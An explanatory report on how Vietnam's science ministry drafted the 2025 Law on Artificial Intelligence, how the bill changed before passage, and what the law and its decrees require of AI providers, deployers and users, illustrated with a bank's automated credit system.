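# Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Law on Artificial Intelligence

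## Why did Vietnam's science ministry write an AI law?

The Law on Artificial Intelligence (Law No. 134/2025/QH15, the "AI Law") is Vietnam's first statute devoted wholly to AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) drafted it, the National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, places duties on those who build, sell or use them, and provides for public support to a domestic AI industry.

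The Assembly had already passed rules on AI in June 2025, as a chapter of the Law on Digital Technology Industry (Law No. 71/2025/QH15, the DTI Law). MOST started drafting the AI Law to replace that chapter before the chapter had come into force, and the AI Law repealed it.

### How a bill becomes law in Vietnam

Vietnam is a one-party state, and a major law usually starts with the Communist Party. The Politburo, the small group at the top of the Party, issues resolutions that set national goals, and state bodies then turn those goals into legislation. Officials call this "institutionalising" Party policy. The Government picks a ministry to write the bill. That ministry publishes a draft for comment, the Ministry of Justice checks it, and the Government sends it to the National Assembly, where a specialist committee reviews it and writes a report. The Standing Committee, which runs the Assembly's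 business between sessions, adds comments and decides whether the bill can go to the full Assembly for debate and a vote. Laws often leave out details, which the Government then sets in decrees, the prime minister in decisions and ministries in circulars.

The AI bill went through this process in about three and a half months. The Government gave MOST the job in late August 2025, and the ministry published a draft in late September, according to *Vietnam's draft AI law* (2025) by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Public comment ran until 20 October. The Ministry of Justice dated its appraisal, *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), two days before that deadline. The Government's formal submission, *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 7 November, and the Assembly's Committee for Science, Technology and Environment had finished its report by 17 November.

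*The Law on Artificial Intelligence must ensure four key pillars* (2025), published in MOST's own *Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology*, covered the Standing Committee's discussion. The Assembly's chairman, Trần Thanh Mẫn, told the drafters to avoid overlaps with laws for particular sectors and said the Government would be responsible for detailed guidance. The committee agreed to send the bill to the floor, and its vice chairman, Lê Minh Hoan, acknowledged that everyone had worked under time pressure. The science minister presented the bill to the full Assembly on 21 November, less than three weeks before the vote.

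### The ministry and its two ministers

The Ministry of Science and Technology grew out of a state science commission of the late 1950s. For most of its history it handled research, intellectual property, technical standards and nuclear safety, while the Ministry of Information and Communications handled digital policy. On 18 February 2025 the National Assembly approved a merger of the two ministries as part of a wider effort to shrink the government. The merger took effect on 1 March, and the combined ministry kept the science ministry's name.

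A day later the Government set out the ministry's functions and structure in a decree, *Nghị định 55/2025/NĐ-CP* (2025). The new MOST had 25 units, 22 of them administrative, according to the VnExpress news report *Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ có 25 đầu mối*. It now had departments for telecommunications, radio frequencies, the IT industry and national digital transformation, as well as the older ones for intellectual property and nuclear safety. None of the 22 had AI in its name, so the Department of Digital Technology and Artificial Intelligence, one of the units that now handle AI, came later. MOST also has a research institute in the field, the National Institute of Digital Technology and Digital Transformation (NIDiT).

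Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, until then the information minister, took charge of the merged ministry on 1 March 2025. He announced the AI Law, presented it to the Assembly and was still in office when it took effect. Vũ Hải Quân succeeded him on 8 April 2026, before the Government issued its detailed rules for applying the law at the end of that month.

### Policy before there were legal duties

Until 2025 Vietnam promoted AI and encouraged developers to act responsibly, but it had no law specifically on AI. In 2021 the prime minister issued the *National strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2030* on the science minister's proposal. Its guiding points describe AI as a foundation technology of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" that should raise productive capacity and national competitiveness, and they tie AI research to economic development, defence and security. *Vietnam's multi-layered AI development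 framework* (2026), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, summarises the aim as strengthening the domestic AI ecosystem and making Vietnam a regional centre of AI innovation.

Three years later, in June 2024, the ministry issued Decision 1290, which gave guidelines for responsible research and development of AI systems. Its principles include transparency, safety, privacy and accountability. Tilleke & Gibbins describe it as the country's first national AI ethics code. The ministry encouraged organisations to adopt the principles but did not legally require them to.

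Vietnam made two larger commitments in December 2024. On 5 December the Government signed an agreement with Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, to set up an AI research and development centre and an AI data centre in Vietnam. The agreement covered investment and capacity, not regulation. On 22 December the Politburo adopted Resolution 57, on breakthroughs in science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. The resolution set a goal for Vietnam to rank among the top three countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and development, according to *Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence hoped to create enough space for AI* on VietnamPlus, the state news agency's site. It also called for the country to gradually master several strategic technologies, including AI, and to spread AI applications through key sectors.

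Ministers had a ranking to reach by 2030. By August 2025 the Government had made AI one of 11 priority technology fields. The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam to pass first artificial intelligence law and unveil national strategy* lists four kinds of product within that field: large Vietnamese-language models, virtual assistants, sector-specific AI and AI-driven analytics.

### The DTI Law and its AI chapter

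The information ministry began work on the DTI Law in 2023, before the ministry merged with MOST. It was primarily an industrial law. Hùng, then still information minister, took the bill to the Standing Committee on 8 October 2024 and said its main purpose was to make digital technology a vital sector of the economy, according to Vietnam Hội nhập's *Vietnam to boost digital tech sector with new law* (2024). Deputy Prime Minister Lê Thành Long later presented a version with 73 articles to the full Assembly. Long wanted Vietnamese companies to move from assembly and outsourcing to design, production and mastery of core technologies, according to VietNamNet's *Superior policies urgently needed for Vietnam's digital technology growth*.

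This bill took nearly nine months to go from submission to passage, whereas the AI bill would take 33 days. The Government submitted it on 25 September 2024, and the Assembly's science committee then reworked it. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Bảng so sánh dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2025) shows the committee's deletions and additions beside the Government's text. Meanwhile, the information ministry ceased to exist, and Hùng and the bill both moved to MOST. The Assembly passed the law on 14 June 2025, with 441 of the 445 deputies who took part voting in favour.

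Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam's Digital Tech Industry Law* (2025) gives a compact account of what the AI chapter contained. It opened with seven principles for developers, providers and deployers (roughly, those who build AI systems, those who put them on the market and those who use them in their work). People had to keep control of AI systems, for instance, and risk management had to cover a system's whole life. The chapter then divided AI systems into groups:

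- High-risk systems were those that, in certain uses, could seriously threaten or harm individuals or the public interest.
- High-impact systems were multi-purpose systems with many users, a large number of parameters (the internal values that a model learns in training) and the capacity to process very large amounts of data.
- Everything else fell into a residual group.

High-risk and high-impact systems both had to meet requirements on technical quality, transparency, data governance, monitoring and cybersecurity. The chapter also had two labelling rules. A system that dealt directly with people had to make clear that it was AI, and digital products made by AI had to carry a mark that users or machines could detect. The second rule covered only types of product that the science minister had put on an official list, so no product needed a mark until the minister published one.

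The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins observed in August 2025 that the DTI Law mainly provided a framework and policy statements, with specific rules to follow in decrees and circulars. The firm still advised companies to start listing their AI systems and documenting the risks.

### Why the chapter did not last

On 29 August 2025, eleven weeks after the DTI vote, Hùng announced that Vietnam would pass an AI law by the end of the year. The AI chapter was not due to apply until 1 January 2026, so no company had yet had to comply with it. How it worked in practice therefore cannot be why the Government dropped it.

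According to VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister, Hùng, justified the bill to the Assembly on 21 November by saying it would fill "legal gaps". He said it would also take over the AI rules of the DTI Law and abolish them there. In its submission, the Government raised concerns about deepfakes, which people can use for fraud, defamation and false news, and about the tendency of lawmaking to lag behind technology. Unlike the DTI chapter, the November bill also included a class of "unacceptable-risk" systems that nobody in Vietnam could develop, supply or use.

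After the vote, Hạo Thiên gave a fuller version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology*, published in the newspaper *Lao Động*. Hạo Thiên wrote that AI had spread through finance, health, education and government, but the rules for it were scattered across many laws. This made it hard to control risks to personal data or determine who was liable when an AI system caused harm. It also left companies without a stable legal basis for investing and testing. Trần Văn Sơn, NIDiT's deputy director, told the paper that a separate law was "inevitable" in these conditions.

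Two outside lawyers, Nguyễn Hữu Tuấn and Alex Do of Baker McKenzie, accepted part of this. While the draft was still open for comment, they wrote that the DTI Law held only "initial provisions" on AI, which seemed "to not be enough". They thought a standalone law was clearly meant to protect rights and security, make the country more competitive, close gaps and bring AI oversight under one statute. They also wrote that the ministry had "rushed the draft out", and took this as a sign of how urgently the Government wanted to consolidate its rules.

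The gaps in the DTI chapter help explain the AI Law, but not the hurry to write it. If the chapter only lacked detail, the Government could have supplied that by decree, as was expected under the DTI Law. The AI Law didn't supply it either, since Hùng, Mẫn and Sơn all described it as also being a framework law that leaves the specifics to the Government. It would have been harder to add new substance by decree, such as a class of banned systems that the DTI Law never mentioned.

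Not everyone in the Assembly agreed that scattered rules were the problem. The science committee supported a separate law because it would create a single, coherent system of management, but warned that the boundaries between the bill and the DTI Law, the Data Law and the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation were still unclear. VJST also recorded a suggestion from the review that the AI Law should serve as a foundation and that each specialised law should have its own chapter on AI. That would spread AI rules over more statutes, though with a common base.

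Hùng's speeches before the draft came out had a different emphasis. On 29 August he called AI national infrastructure, comparable to electricity, telecommunications and the internet, and said that it "must be developed quickly, but also safely and humanely". On 15 September, at a conference in Hanoi, he said the coming law was "not just a legal framework but a declaration of national vision". VietNamNet's report on that speech, *Vietnam set to pass AI law and updated strategy by year end*, lists six principles he named for the law and a new national strategy. Three concern the control of AI: governance by risk, transparency with accountability, and keeping people at the centre. The other three are self-reliance in AI, AI as a driver of growth, and digital sovereignty, by which he meant national control of data, infrastructure and AI technology.

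To support these aims, he said, Vietnam would build a national AI supercomputing centre and shared open datasets, and the ministry's technology innovation fund would spend at least 40 percent of its budget on AI applications, including vouchers for small companies that adopt Vietnamese AI products. (His deputy, Bùi Thế Duy, gave a figure of 30 to 40 percent in remarks that VietNamNet reported when the law passed.) Press reports of Hùng's two speeches include no criticism of the DTI chapter.

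The ministry had two reasons, and national ambition probably weighed more in the decision to act at once. The DTI Law gave AI projects tax, land and customs advantages, but it also covered semiconductors and digital assets, and its AI rules were a single chapter in a law about the digital technology industry. A minister who wanted to present AI as national infrastructure had good reason to want a law with AI in the title. Sơn emphasized that the law put Vietnam alongside the European Union, Japan and South Korea, which he named as the others with their own AI laws.

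Resolution 57 helps explain this ambition, and Hùng told the Assembly that the bill would put Party resolutions into effect. But the resolution does not fully explain the timing, because the Politburo had adopted it six months before the Assembly passed the DTI Law. The merger of the science and information ministries may also help explain it. The 2021 strategy and the 2024 principles had come from the old science ministry, and the DTI bill from the information ministry. One minister became responsible for all of them only in March 2025, when the DTI bill was already before the Assembly and three months from its final vote. Letting the bill pass and writing a new law afterwards would have been simpler than rebuilding it around AI at that stage, although Hùng never gave this as his reason.

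## How did the bill change between the first draft and the vote?

MOST's first public draft was longer and stricter than the law that the National Assembly passed ten weeks later. It had at least 57 articles, and the final law has 35. The drafters dropped two bans on surveillance, the duties for suppliers of general-purpose AI models, a national AI commission and fines tied to company revenue. The surveillance bans were dropped within a week, and the fines were removed, restored and removed again.

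After the Government's instruction in late August 2025, the main dates were:

- **29 September:** MOST published its draft for comment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology opened consultation on Draft Law*, an entry in a database of digital regulation.
- **6 and 10 October:** revised drafts followed.
- **15 October:** MOST, the Assembly's science committee and the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI) held a workshop on the bill in Hanoi.
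- **20 October:** public comment closed after three weeks, on the day the Assembly's session opened.
- **17 November:** the Standing Committee discussed the bill.
- **21 November:** Hùng presented it to the full Assembly.
- **27 November:** deputies debated it.
- **10 December:** they passed it.

### The September draft

According to DFDL's *Vietnam* (2025), a law firm's summary of the September text, the draft sorted AI systems into four risk levels. It banned systems at the top level, "unacceptable" risk. High-risk systems, in fields such as health care, finance and transport, needed government approval before launch. Systems that dealt directly with people or generated content counted as medium-risk and had to meet transparency rules. Everything else was low-risk and faced little oversight.

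Two of the bans at the top level concerned surveillance. One barred law enforcement from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as matching faces on live camera footage against a database, except in serious criminal cases and with special approval. The other, which Digital Policy Alert records, covered emotion recognition in workplaces and education, such as software that infers what people feel from their faces or voices. The draft also banned AI that manipulates people in ways that harm them, social scoring that leads to unfair discrimination, facial-recognition databases built by indiscriminate scraping, and fake content that threatens national security.

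The draft had separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can serve many different tasks. Baker McKenzie's lawyers wrote that these rules drew heavily on EU concepts. The draft required suppliers to document their models, comply with intellectual-property law and reduce risks. Suppliers of models capable enough to pose "systemic" risks to markets or society also had to test them against deliberate attacks, secure them and report incidents.

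Providers of high-risk systems had to disclose how those systems reached decisions. They also had to let people request human review of automated decisions, according to a second Digital Policy Alert entry.

For enforcement, the draft proposed a National AI Commission. The commission and MOST could inspect and suspend AI systems, or ban them permanently if the systems threatened national security. Large organisations that committed serious violations could be fined a percentage of their global revenue from the previous year, though the draft left the percentage to the Government.

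### Revisions during the consultation

A new version followed within a week. Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) is marked version 2.0 and dated 6 October, and like other Vietnamese bills it carries the name of the Assembly (Quốc hội). Its list of prohibited systems includes social scoring, large facial-recognition databases, and AI meant to oppose the Vietnamese state, but not real-time biometric identification or emotion recognition.

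The two surveillance bans had therefore been removed nine days before the workshop, so nothing said there can explain their removal. Other ministries may have objected to them, since the first ban would have applied to the police, but there is no evidence of who asked for either ban to be removed.

The 6 October draft did not include the revenue-based fines either. It referred instead to the general law on administrative penalties and the Criminal Code. On human review, it differed by letting people affected by a high-risk system's decision ask for a reasonable explanation of the input data, the processing and the grounds for the result. State agencies could not leave decisions that directly affected people's rights entirely to software, unless a specialised law allowed it.

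Other parts of the draft were still demanding. A general-purpose model counted as posing systemic risk if the computing power used to train it passed a threshold that the Government would set, if it had a significant impact in Vietnam, or if the commission designated it. High-risk systems in key fields had to store and process their data inside the country. If someone suing over harm from AI showed real damage and a reasonable claim, a court could presume that the AI system had caused the damage, and the defendant then had to prove otherwise.

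The prime minister was to chair the commission, and at least 30 percent of its members were to come from outside the state. Four days later the drafters had reached version 5.0, which was also titled *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Quốc hội, 2025). They had kept the commission but dropped the 30 percent quota.

### What businesses asked for

VNA's *Vietnam needs legal framework for safe, transparent AI development* reported that lawyers, academics, journalists and companies attended the workshop on 15 October. VCCI (2025) described the workshop's purpose as making the rules reasonable and feasible while protecting businesses' rights and interests. VCCI's head of legal affairs, Đậu Anh Tuấn, wanted a flexible law that would reduce paperwork for companies, encourage investment in data infrastructure and make clear who was accountable for what.

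The text changed so fast that it was hard to comment on the current version. FPT Software, a large Vietnamese technology company, said its comments addressed the 10 October draft, but the article numbers it cited match the 6 October one. In *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), Trần Vũ Hà Minh, the company's chief adviser on responsible AI, warned that self-classification could add considerably to the burden on companies that supply many AI systems. Minh wrote that few people in Vietnam understood both the algorithms and the law, and that companies needed templates and practical guides, starting with chatbots, which are often the first AI tool a business adopts.

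FPT's specific requests can be checked against the law in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government news portal's full English translation:

- FPT wanted companies to be able to hire outside assessors. The law allows this for high-risk systems.
- It wanted a light notice or registration before launch instead of a licence. Providers now notify MOST of how they have classified medium- and high-risk systems, although high-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment.
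- It wanted duties for developers to match those for providers and deployers. Developers have duties when something goes wrong, but the article on managing high-risk systems gives them none of their own.
- It wanted a definition of the "technical dossier" that companies must keep. The law does not define it.

FPT also suggested a transition of 12 to 18 months for systems already in use, and the law gives 12 months, or 18 in health care, education and finance. The earlier drafts imposed more obligations but gave companies much longer to meet them. Duties for high-risk systems would have applied in full only from July 2027, and systems already in use would then have had another two years.

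EuroCham, which represents European businesses in Vietnam, made four recommendations (EuroCham, 2025). First, it wanted the law to cover more. The draft excluded internal projects that had not reached the market, which EuroCham thought could leave a legal gap. The final law does not have that exclusion and exempts only AI used solely for defence, security and cipher work. EuroCham also asked for duties for users, and the law includes some. For example, users of high-risk systems must follow operating procedures and report incidents. Third, EuroCham wanted specific protection for children. The law bans exploiting children's vulnerabilities to cause harm, but the October draft already had a similar ban based on age. Finally, EuroCham asked for a clearer definition of high-risk AI, but the law leaves much of that definition to the Government.

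Smaller commenters had narrower concerns. The legal information service LuatVietnam, in *Một số góp ý với Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), asked for more flexible pre-launch checks that would not delay new products, and for clearer limits on what needed a label. It also wanted AI products to cite the sources of their knowledge, which the law does not require. The law firm Lexcomm wrote to the committee and the ministry about the same transparency and labelling article in *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025).

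Several of these requests resemble provisions in the final law, but there is no evidence that any of them led to a particular change. The ministry also had other advice to consider, including the Ministry of Justice's appraisal.

### The bill that reached the Assembly

By 17 November the bill was down to 36 articles but still had four levels of risk. The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks* describes the top level as systems that could do serious, irreparable harm to human rights, national security or public order, or that are created for illegal acts. It lists four kinds: those that support illegal activity, those that use simulated people or events to deceive or manipulate, those that exploit vulnerable groups, and those that make or spread fake content dangerous to security.

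Revenue-based fines were reintroduced. According to VietNamNet, an organisation could be fined up to 2 percent of its previous year's revenue for serious violations, and up to 2 percent of its global revenue for repeated ones. In the same report, VietNamNet gives a maximum administrative fine of VND 2 billion (about $76,000) for organisations and VND 1 billion for individuals, but doesn't explain how the fixed and revenue-based limits fit together. Two percent of revenue exceeds VND 2 billion for any company with revenue above VND 100 billion, so the fixed cap was probably meant for ordinary violations.

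The November bill also treated damage from high-risk AI as coming from a "source of extreme danger", so providers and deployers would have to pay compensation even if they were not at fault, unless the Civil Code exempted them. It required labels on AI-generated content used in advertising, propaganda or public information, and on AI-generated content that could be mistaken for real.

The science committee, chaired by Nguyễn Thanh Hải, supported the bill's main policies but wanted more detail. It asked for clearer criteria for sorting systems by risk and for explicit bans on using deepfakes for fraud, defamation, election manipulation and political disruption. According to VietNamNet, it also asked for rules on data quality, mandatory cybersecurity protection for national AI infrastructure, and a clearer division of responsibility that would cover foreign companies serving Vietnam from abroad.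 Hải wanted the law to separate deliberate violations from negligence and from unforeseeable technical failures.

The law includes part of what the committee asked for. It names some criteria for classifying systems: their effect on rights, safety and security, the sector they are used in, and how many people they reach. That wording may already have been in the November bill, so it may not be a response to the committee. The law also specifies who compensates victims of high-risk systems first and who can then be asked to reimburse that party. It does not list the deepfake offences separately or draw Hải's distinction between kinds of fault.

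On 17 November, Assembly Vice Chairman Trần Quang Phương said the risk rules had to suit what Vietnam could manage in practice, and asked for a single mechanism setting out the Government's coordinating role and each ministry's responsibilities. The same day, Chairman Mẫn asked for stronger protection for personal data and privacy, and consistency with the Cybersecurity Law and international conventions on cybercrime.

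### What the final law dropped

The table compares the three versions on the main disputed or abandoned points. The November column relies on press accounts of the bill, which did not cover every point.

| | September draft | November bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four, including "unacceptable" | Four, including "unacceptable" | Three: high, medium and low |
| Real-time biometric identification in public | Banned for law enforcement, with exceptions | Not among the reported bans | No specific ban |
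| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Banned | Not among the reported bans | No specific ban |
| General-purpose models | Duties for all, with more for systemic risk | Not in press accounts | No specific duties, only state support |
| Human review of automated decisions | A right to request it | Not in press accounts | No such right, but high-risk systems must allow human oversight |
| National AI Commission | Yes | Not in press accounts | No; MOST is the lead agency |
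| Revenue-based fines | Yes, at a rate the Government would set | Up to 2% of revenue | None |

The loss of the "unacceptable" level had a limited effect, because the four kinds of system that the November bill would have banned correspond closely to four purposes in the law's article on prohibited acts. The law does omit the general category of systems capable of serious, irreparable harm, which could have covered uses that nobody had thought to list. It also has no direct equivalent of the September bans on social scoring and scraped facial databases. Some scraping may still be illegal, because the law forbids using data for AI in ways that break data-protection rules.

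The version put to the vote also dropped the right to an explanation that was in the October drafts. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must give affected people public information about how a system works in general, but they don't have to explain how it decided a particular person's case. The presumption that would have helped claimants in court was also removed.

VNA's *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Hùng explained some of the changes to the Assembly just before the vote. The Government would oversee AI centrally, with MOST coordinating, so there would be no separate commission. This is close to what Phương had asked for, although VNA does not connect the two. To keep the law from going out of date, Hùng preferred a list of high-risk systems that the prime minister could update at any time, rather than a fixed classification in the statute.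 This partly answers the committee's request for clearer criteria by moving the detail out of the law.

The law requires a conformity assessment for all high-risk systems. An outside body must assess those on a special list of systems requiring certification, but providers can assess the rest themselves. VNA also reports, less precisely, that conformity assessment would apply only to high-risk systems on the prime minister's list.

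The legal news service MLex headlined its report *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*. VNA's account of Hùng's explanation gives no reason for dropping the revenue-based fines. MOST's announcement, *First-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence approved* (2025), stresses the balance between controlling risk and promoting innovation and does not mention the fines.

Of the 434 deputies who voted, 429 (almost 99 percent) approved the law. VNA reports 90.7 percent, which is the 429 as a share of all deputies, including those who did not vote. MLex mistakenly applies that percentage to the 434 who voted.

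## What does the law require, and who enforces it?

The AI Law applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals that research, develop, supply or use AI systems in Vietnam. It exempts AI used solely for defence, security or cipher work (the encryption of state communications), so it seems to apply to a police system used for both intelligence and ordinary paperwork.

The DTI Law's AI chapter was nominally in force for the two months before the AI Law repealed it. The AI Law also repealed four related provisions but left the rest of the DTI Law in place.

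Duties depend on whether a party is a developer, provider, deployer or user. A party is a developer only if it directly controls a system's methods, training data or parameters. A company that sells a system under its own brand is its provider, even if someone else built it. Users deal directly with a system or use its output, and someone who uses AI only for private purposes is a user but not a deployer. One company can have several roles at once.

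### Prohibited acts

Article 7 of the law, in VGP's translation, forbids using AI to break the law or infringe other people's rights. It also forbids developing, supplying or using AI for four purposes: illegal acts, deception with simulated people or events, exploitation of vulnerable groups (such as children, the elderly and ethnic minorities), and fake content that endangers security or public order. These four bans closely match those in the November bill.

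Most of these bans depend on harm or intent. Deception, for instance, is banned only if it is intentional and systematic and causes serious harm. A deepfake must be labelled, but it is not illegal simply because it is fake.

The same article prohibits anyone from disabling or falsifying the controls that let people oversee an AI system, hiding information that the law requires them to disclose, or removing a mandatory label. It also prohibits using research, testing or auditing as a cover for illegal acts.

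### Risk levels and the notice to MOST

The law sorts AI systems into three risk levels. High-risk systems can significantly harm life, health, lawful rights and interests, the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems can confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. A customer-service chatbot that passes for a human would be an example. All other systems are low-risk.

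Providers must classify their own AI systems before putting them into use. Decree 142, which the Government issued on 30 April 2026, makes them legally responsible for the accuracy of the result, according to Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* The decree requires classification only for systems, and index.vn notes that a model counts only when it is a component of a specific system. A company therefore doesn't have to classify a language model it publishes on its own, but it must classify a medical assistant that it builds with the model.

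Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes exclusions meant to prevent systems from being placed in too high a risk level. Internal systems, office tools, technical editing software, some back-end processing, and AI for games, films and art may fall outside the high and medium risk levels.

For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider prepares a classification dossier that describes the system, its purpose and setting, the people it affects, its main input data and the measures for managing risk. If the system uses personal data, the provider can replace the dossier with the impact assessment that data-protection law already requires, or combine the two. The provider can also use equivalent international documents.

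The provider then notifies MOST through a national online portal before launch. The notice is a self-declaration, and the portal automatically issues an identification code and a confirmation. MOST does not approve the system at this stage. A provider that cannot determine the risk level can ask the ministry for guidance.

Providers generally do not have to put source code, model parameters or raw training data in the dossier. However, Article 28 requires organisations under inspection to hand over technical dossiers, system logs, training data and other information needed to find the cause of a violation or incident. Officials must keep this material confidential and ask only for what is necessary and proportionate.

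Inspections also depend on risk. Authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically and whenever they see signs of a violation. They monitor medium-risk systems through reports, random checks or independent assessments, and look at low-risk systems mainly after incidents or complaints. If a provider has misdeclared a system, authorities can order reclassification, ask for more documents or suspend the system's use.

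Deployers inherit the provider's classification. If a deployer changes a system in a way that creates a new or higher risk, the deployer must work with the provider to reclassify it. Decree 142 also requires providers to reclassify a system when a serious incident reveals more risk than they had declared.

### Labels and incidents

The labelling rules apply whether or not a system is high-risk. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that users know they are dealing with AI. Providers must also put machine-readable marks, such as metadata or digital signatures, on audio, images and video that their systems generate. The law does not require such marks on text.

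Deployers must tell the public when AI-generated or AI-edited content, including text, could mislead them about whether events or people are real. Deepfakes of real people and recreations of real events need a clearly recognisable label, though films and artworks can carry it in a way that does not spoil the work. The implementing decree lets deployers choose the display format, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). It exempts some technical edits, internal content and research.

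A serious incident is an event that causes or risks significant harm to life, health, human rights, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment, or that disrupts information systems critical to national security. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help to resolve it. Under Decree 142, providers and deployers must send a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent, or within five working days otherwise. They must also preserve logs and data and send a follow-up report within 15 days. The duty to report may be hard to enforce against private users who know only that a chatbot gave a strange answer.

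### High-risk systems and the prime minister's list

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before use, and again if it changes significantly. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene. The deployer must use the system only for its declared purpose, protect data and make sure staff can intervene. Both must warn users and affected people of the system's risks.

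The law's definition of high risk is broad, but in practice a list decides. The prime minister's office issued it as Decision 33 on 30 June 2026, and it took effect on 15 August. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that only listed systems carry the high-risk duties. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) gives the number in each sector:

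| Sector | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Highly automated driving; control of traffic signals, tunnels, bridges and expressways |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | Automatic scoring of applications for ethnic-policy benefits |
| Education | 3 | Automatic grading and ranking of learners; monitoring of their behaviour |
| Health care | 2 | AI-assisted surgery; autonomous surgical robots |
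| Banking | 2 | Automatic electronic transactions; automatic credit decisions |
| Court proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |

Viet Nam News also places control of urban water supply and lighting in the transport group. Hiring is not among the six sectors. Software that rejects job applicants by itself could significantly harm their interests and so meet the law's definition of high-risk, but the high-risk duties won't apply to it unless the prime minister adds it to the list.

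A state agency that operates a high-risk system must also assess the system's impact and publish the report, leaving out secrets and personal data. This extra duty matters for the systems that decide on ethnic-policy benefits. The official who makes a decision remains responsible for it, whatever the software recommended.

### A bank that lets software grant credit

Suppose a bank licenses a system from a software company and uses it to approve or refuse mortgages without a loan officer. The company sells the system under its own brand, so it is the provider and the bank is the deployer. *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (Thuy Dung, 2026), the government's summary, includes systems that "automatically make credit granting decisions", so this one is high-risk.

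Before launch, the company prepares the dossier. The dossier would state that the system decides on mortgages, affects the applicants, and mainly uses their income, debts and repayment history. The company could use its data-protection impact assessment for much of this. It then notifies MOST through the portal and receives the system's code.

The system also needs a conformity assessment. Decision 33 specifies which listed systems need outside certification. For the others, the company remains responsible for the result even if it hires an assessor.

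The labelling rules add little in this case. If applicants deal with the system directly, it must disclose that it is AI. Its approvals and refusals need no machine-readable mark, because that requirement covers only audio, images and video. The bank also doesn't have to give rejected applicants a reason, since the final law dropped the right to an explanation.

Suppose a faulty update makes the system reject hundreds of qualified applicants. This is a serious incident if it seriously infringes their rights or causes significant financial loss. One mistaken refusal would probably not qualify. In a serious incident, the company must correct or suspend the system, the bank must keep the records, and both must report within the deadlines. If the fault also exposed customers' personal data, they would have to report under the data-protection rules too.

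If one of those applicants loses the deposit on a flat, the bank must compensate them first, even if everyone followed the rules. It can then seek reimbursement from the software company, the developer or another responsible party, subject to their contracts. Tilleke & Gibbins call this strict liability that applies even when the provider complies, but the law's text requires the deployer, here the bank, to pay first. The bank does not have to pay if the customer's intentional fault caused all the damage or, in most cases, if the cause was force majeure or an emergency. If hackers caused the damage, they are liable, and the bank or the software company shares liability if it was at fault for letting them in. A bank that built the system itself would have no outside supplier to claim from.

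If the system was already running when the law took effect on 1 March 2026, the bank and the company have until 1 September 2027 to comply, because finance has an 18-month grace period. Most other sectors have 12 months, until 1 March 2027. Authorities can still suspend a system during either grace period if they find that it risks serious harm.

The law gives no grace period to a system launched after 1 March 2026, but Decision 33 appears to. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the September 2027 deadline covers financial systems operating before 15 August 2026, and systems deployed in the six months after that date have until 1 March 2027. Viet Nam News puts the cut-off for existing systems at the date of the decision, 30 June. A bank that launched its system in July 2026 would want legal advice before relying on the September 2027 deadline.

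Many entries on the list apply only when AI output is the sole basis for a decision and nobody meaningfully reviews it. The banking entry covers automatic decisions, so it would not include a system that only advises a loan officer who makes the decision. The company would not need a conformity assessment for such a system, and the special rule that makes the bank pay first would not apply, so the customer would have to rely on ordinary civil law. The system might still be medium-risk if it dealt with applicants directly. Otherwise, it would probably be low-risk.

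This gives banks a reason to keep a person involved, but also to make that role nominal. An officer who approves every recommendation in a few seconds is hardly reviewing them. A provider that relied on such an officer to keep its system off the list would risk being found to have misclassified it.

### Training data and AI-made works

The AI Law leaves most questions about training data and AI-made works to other statutes. Article 7 prohibits collecting or using data to develop, train, test or operate AI in ways that violate the laws on data, personal data, intellectual property or cybersecurity. A developer that trains a model on unlawfully obtained medical records therefore breaks both the AI Law and the Personal Data Protection Law. Companies share datasets for AI by agreement and under the same laws, including the Data Law. The AI Law does not address who owns a picture or text that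 AI produces, or whether copyright protects it. The Intellectual Property Law, which the Assembly amended in the same month it passed the AI Law, governs those questions.

### Enforcement so far

MOST leads, but other ministries can write rules for AI in their sectors, and provincial People's Committees manage AI locally. The State Bank, Vietnam's central bank, could presumably add conditions for AI systems used in lending.

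Providers must notify MOST through a portal that opened almost six months after this duty took effect. The ministry opened it on 28 August 2026, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), a report in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. Companies can use the portal to submit classification notices, incident reports and periodic reports, and to apply for supervised trials. It also publishes assessment results and penalties. Systems that serve the internal operations of Party, political, defence and security agencies do not have to appear there, according to Viet An Law.

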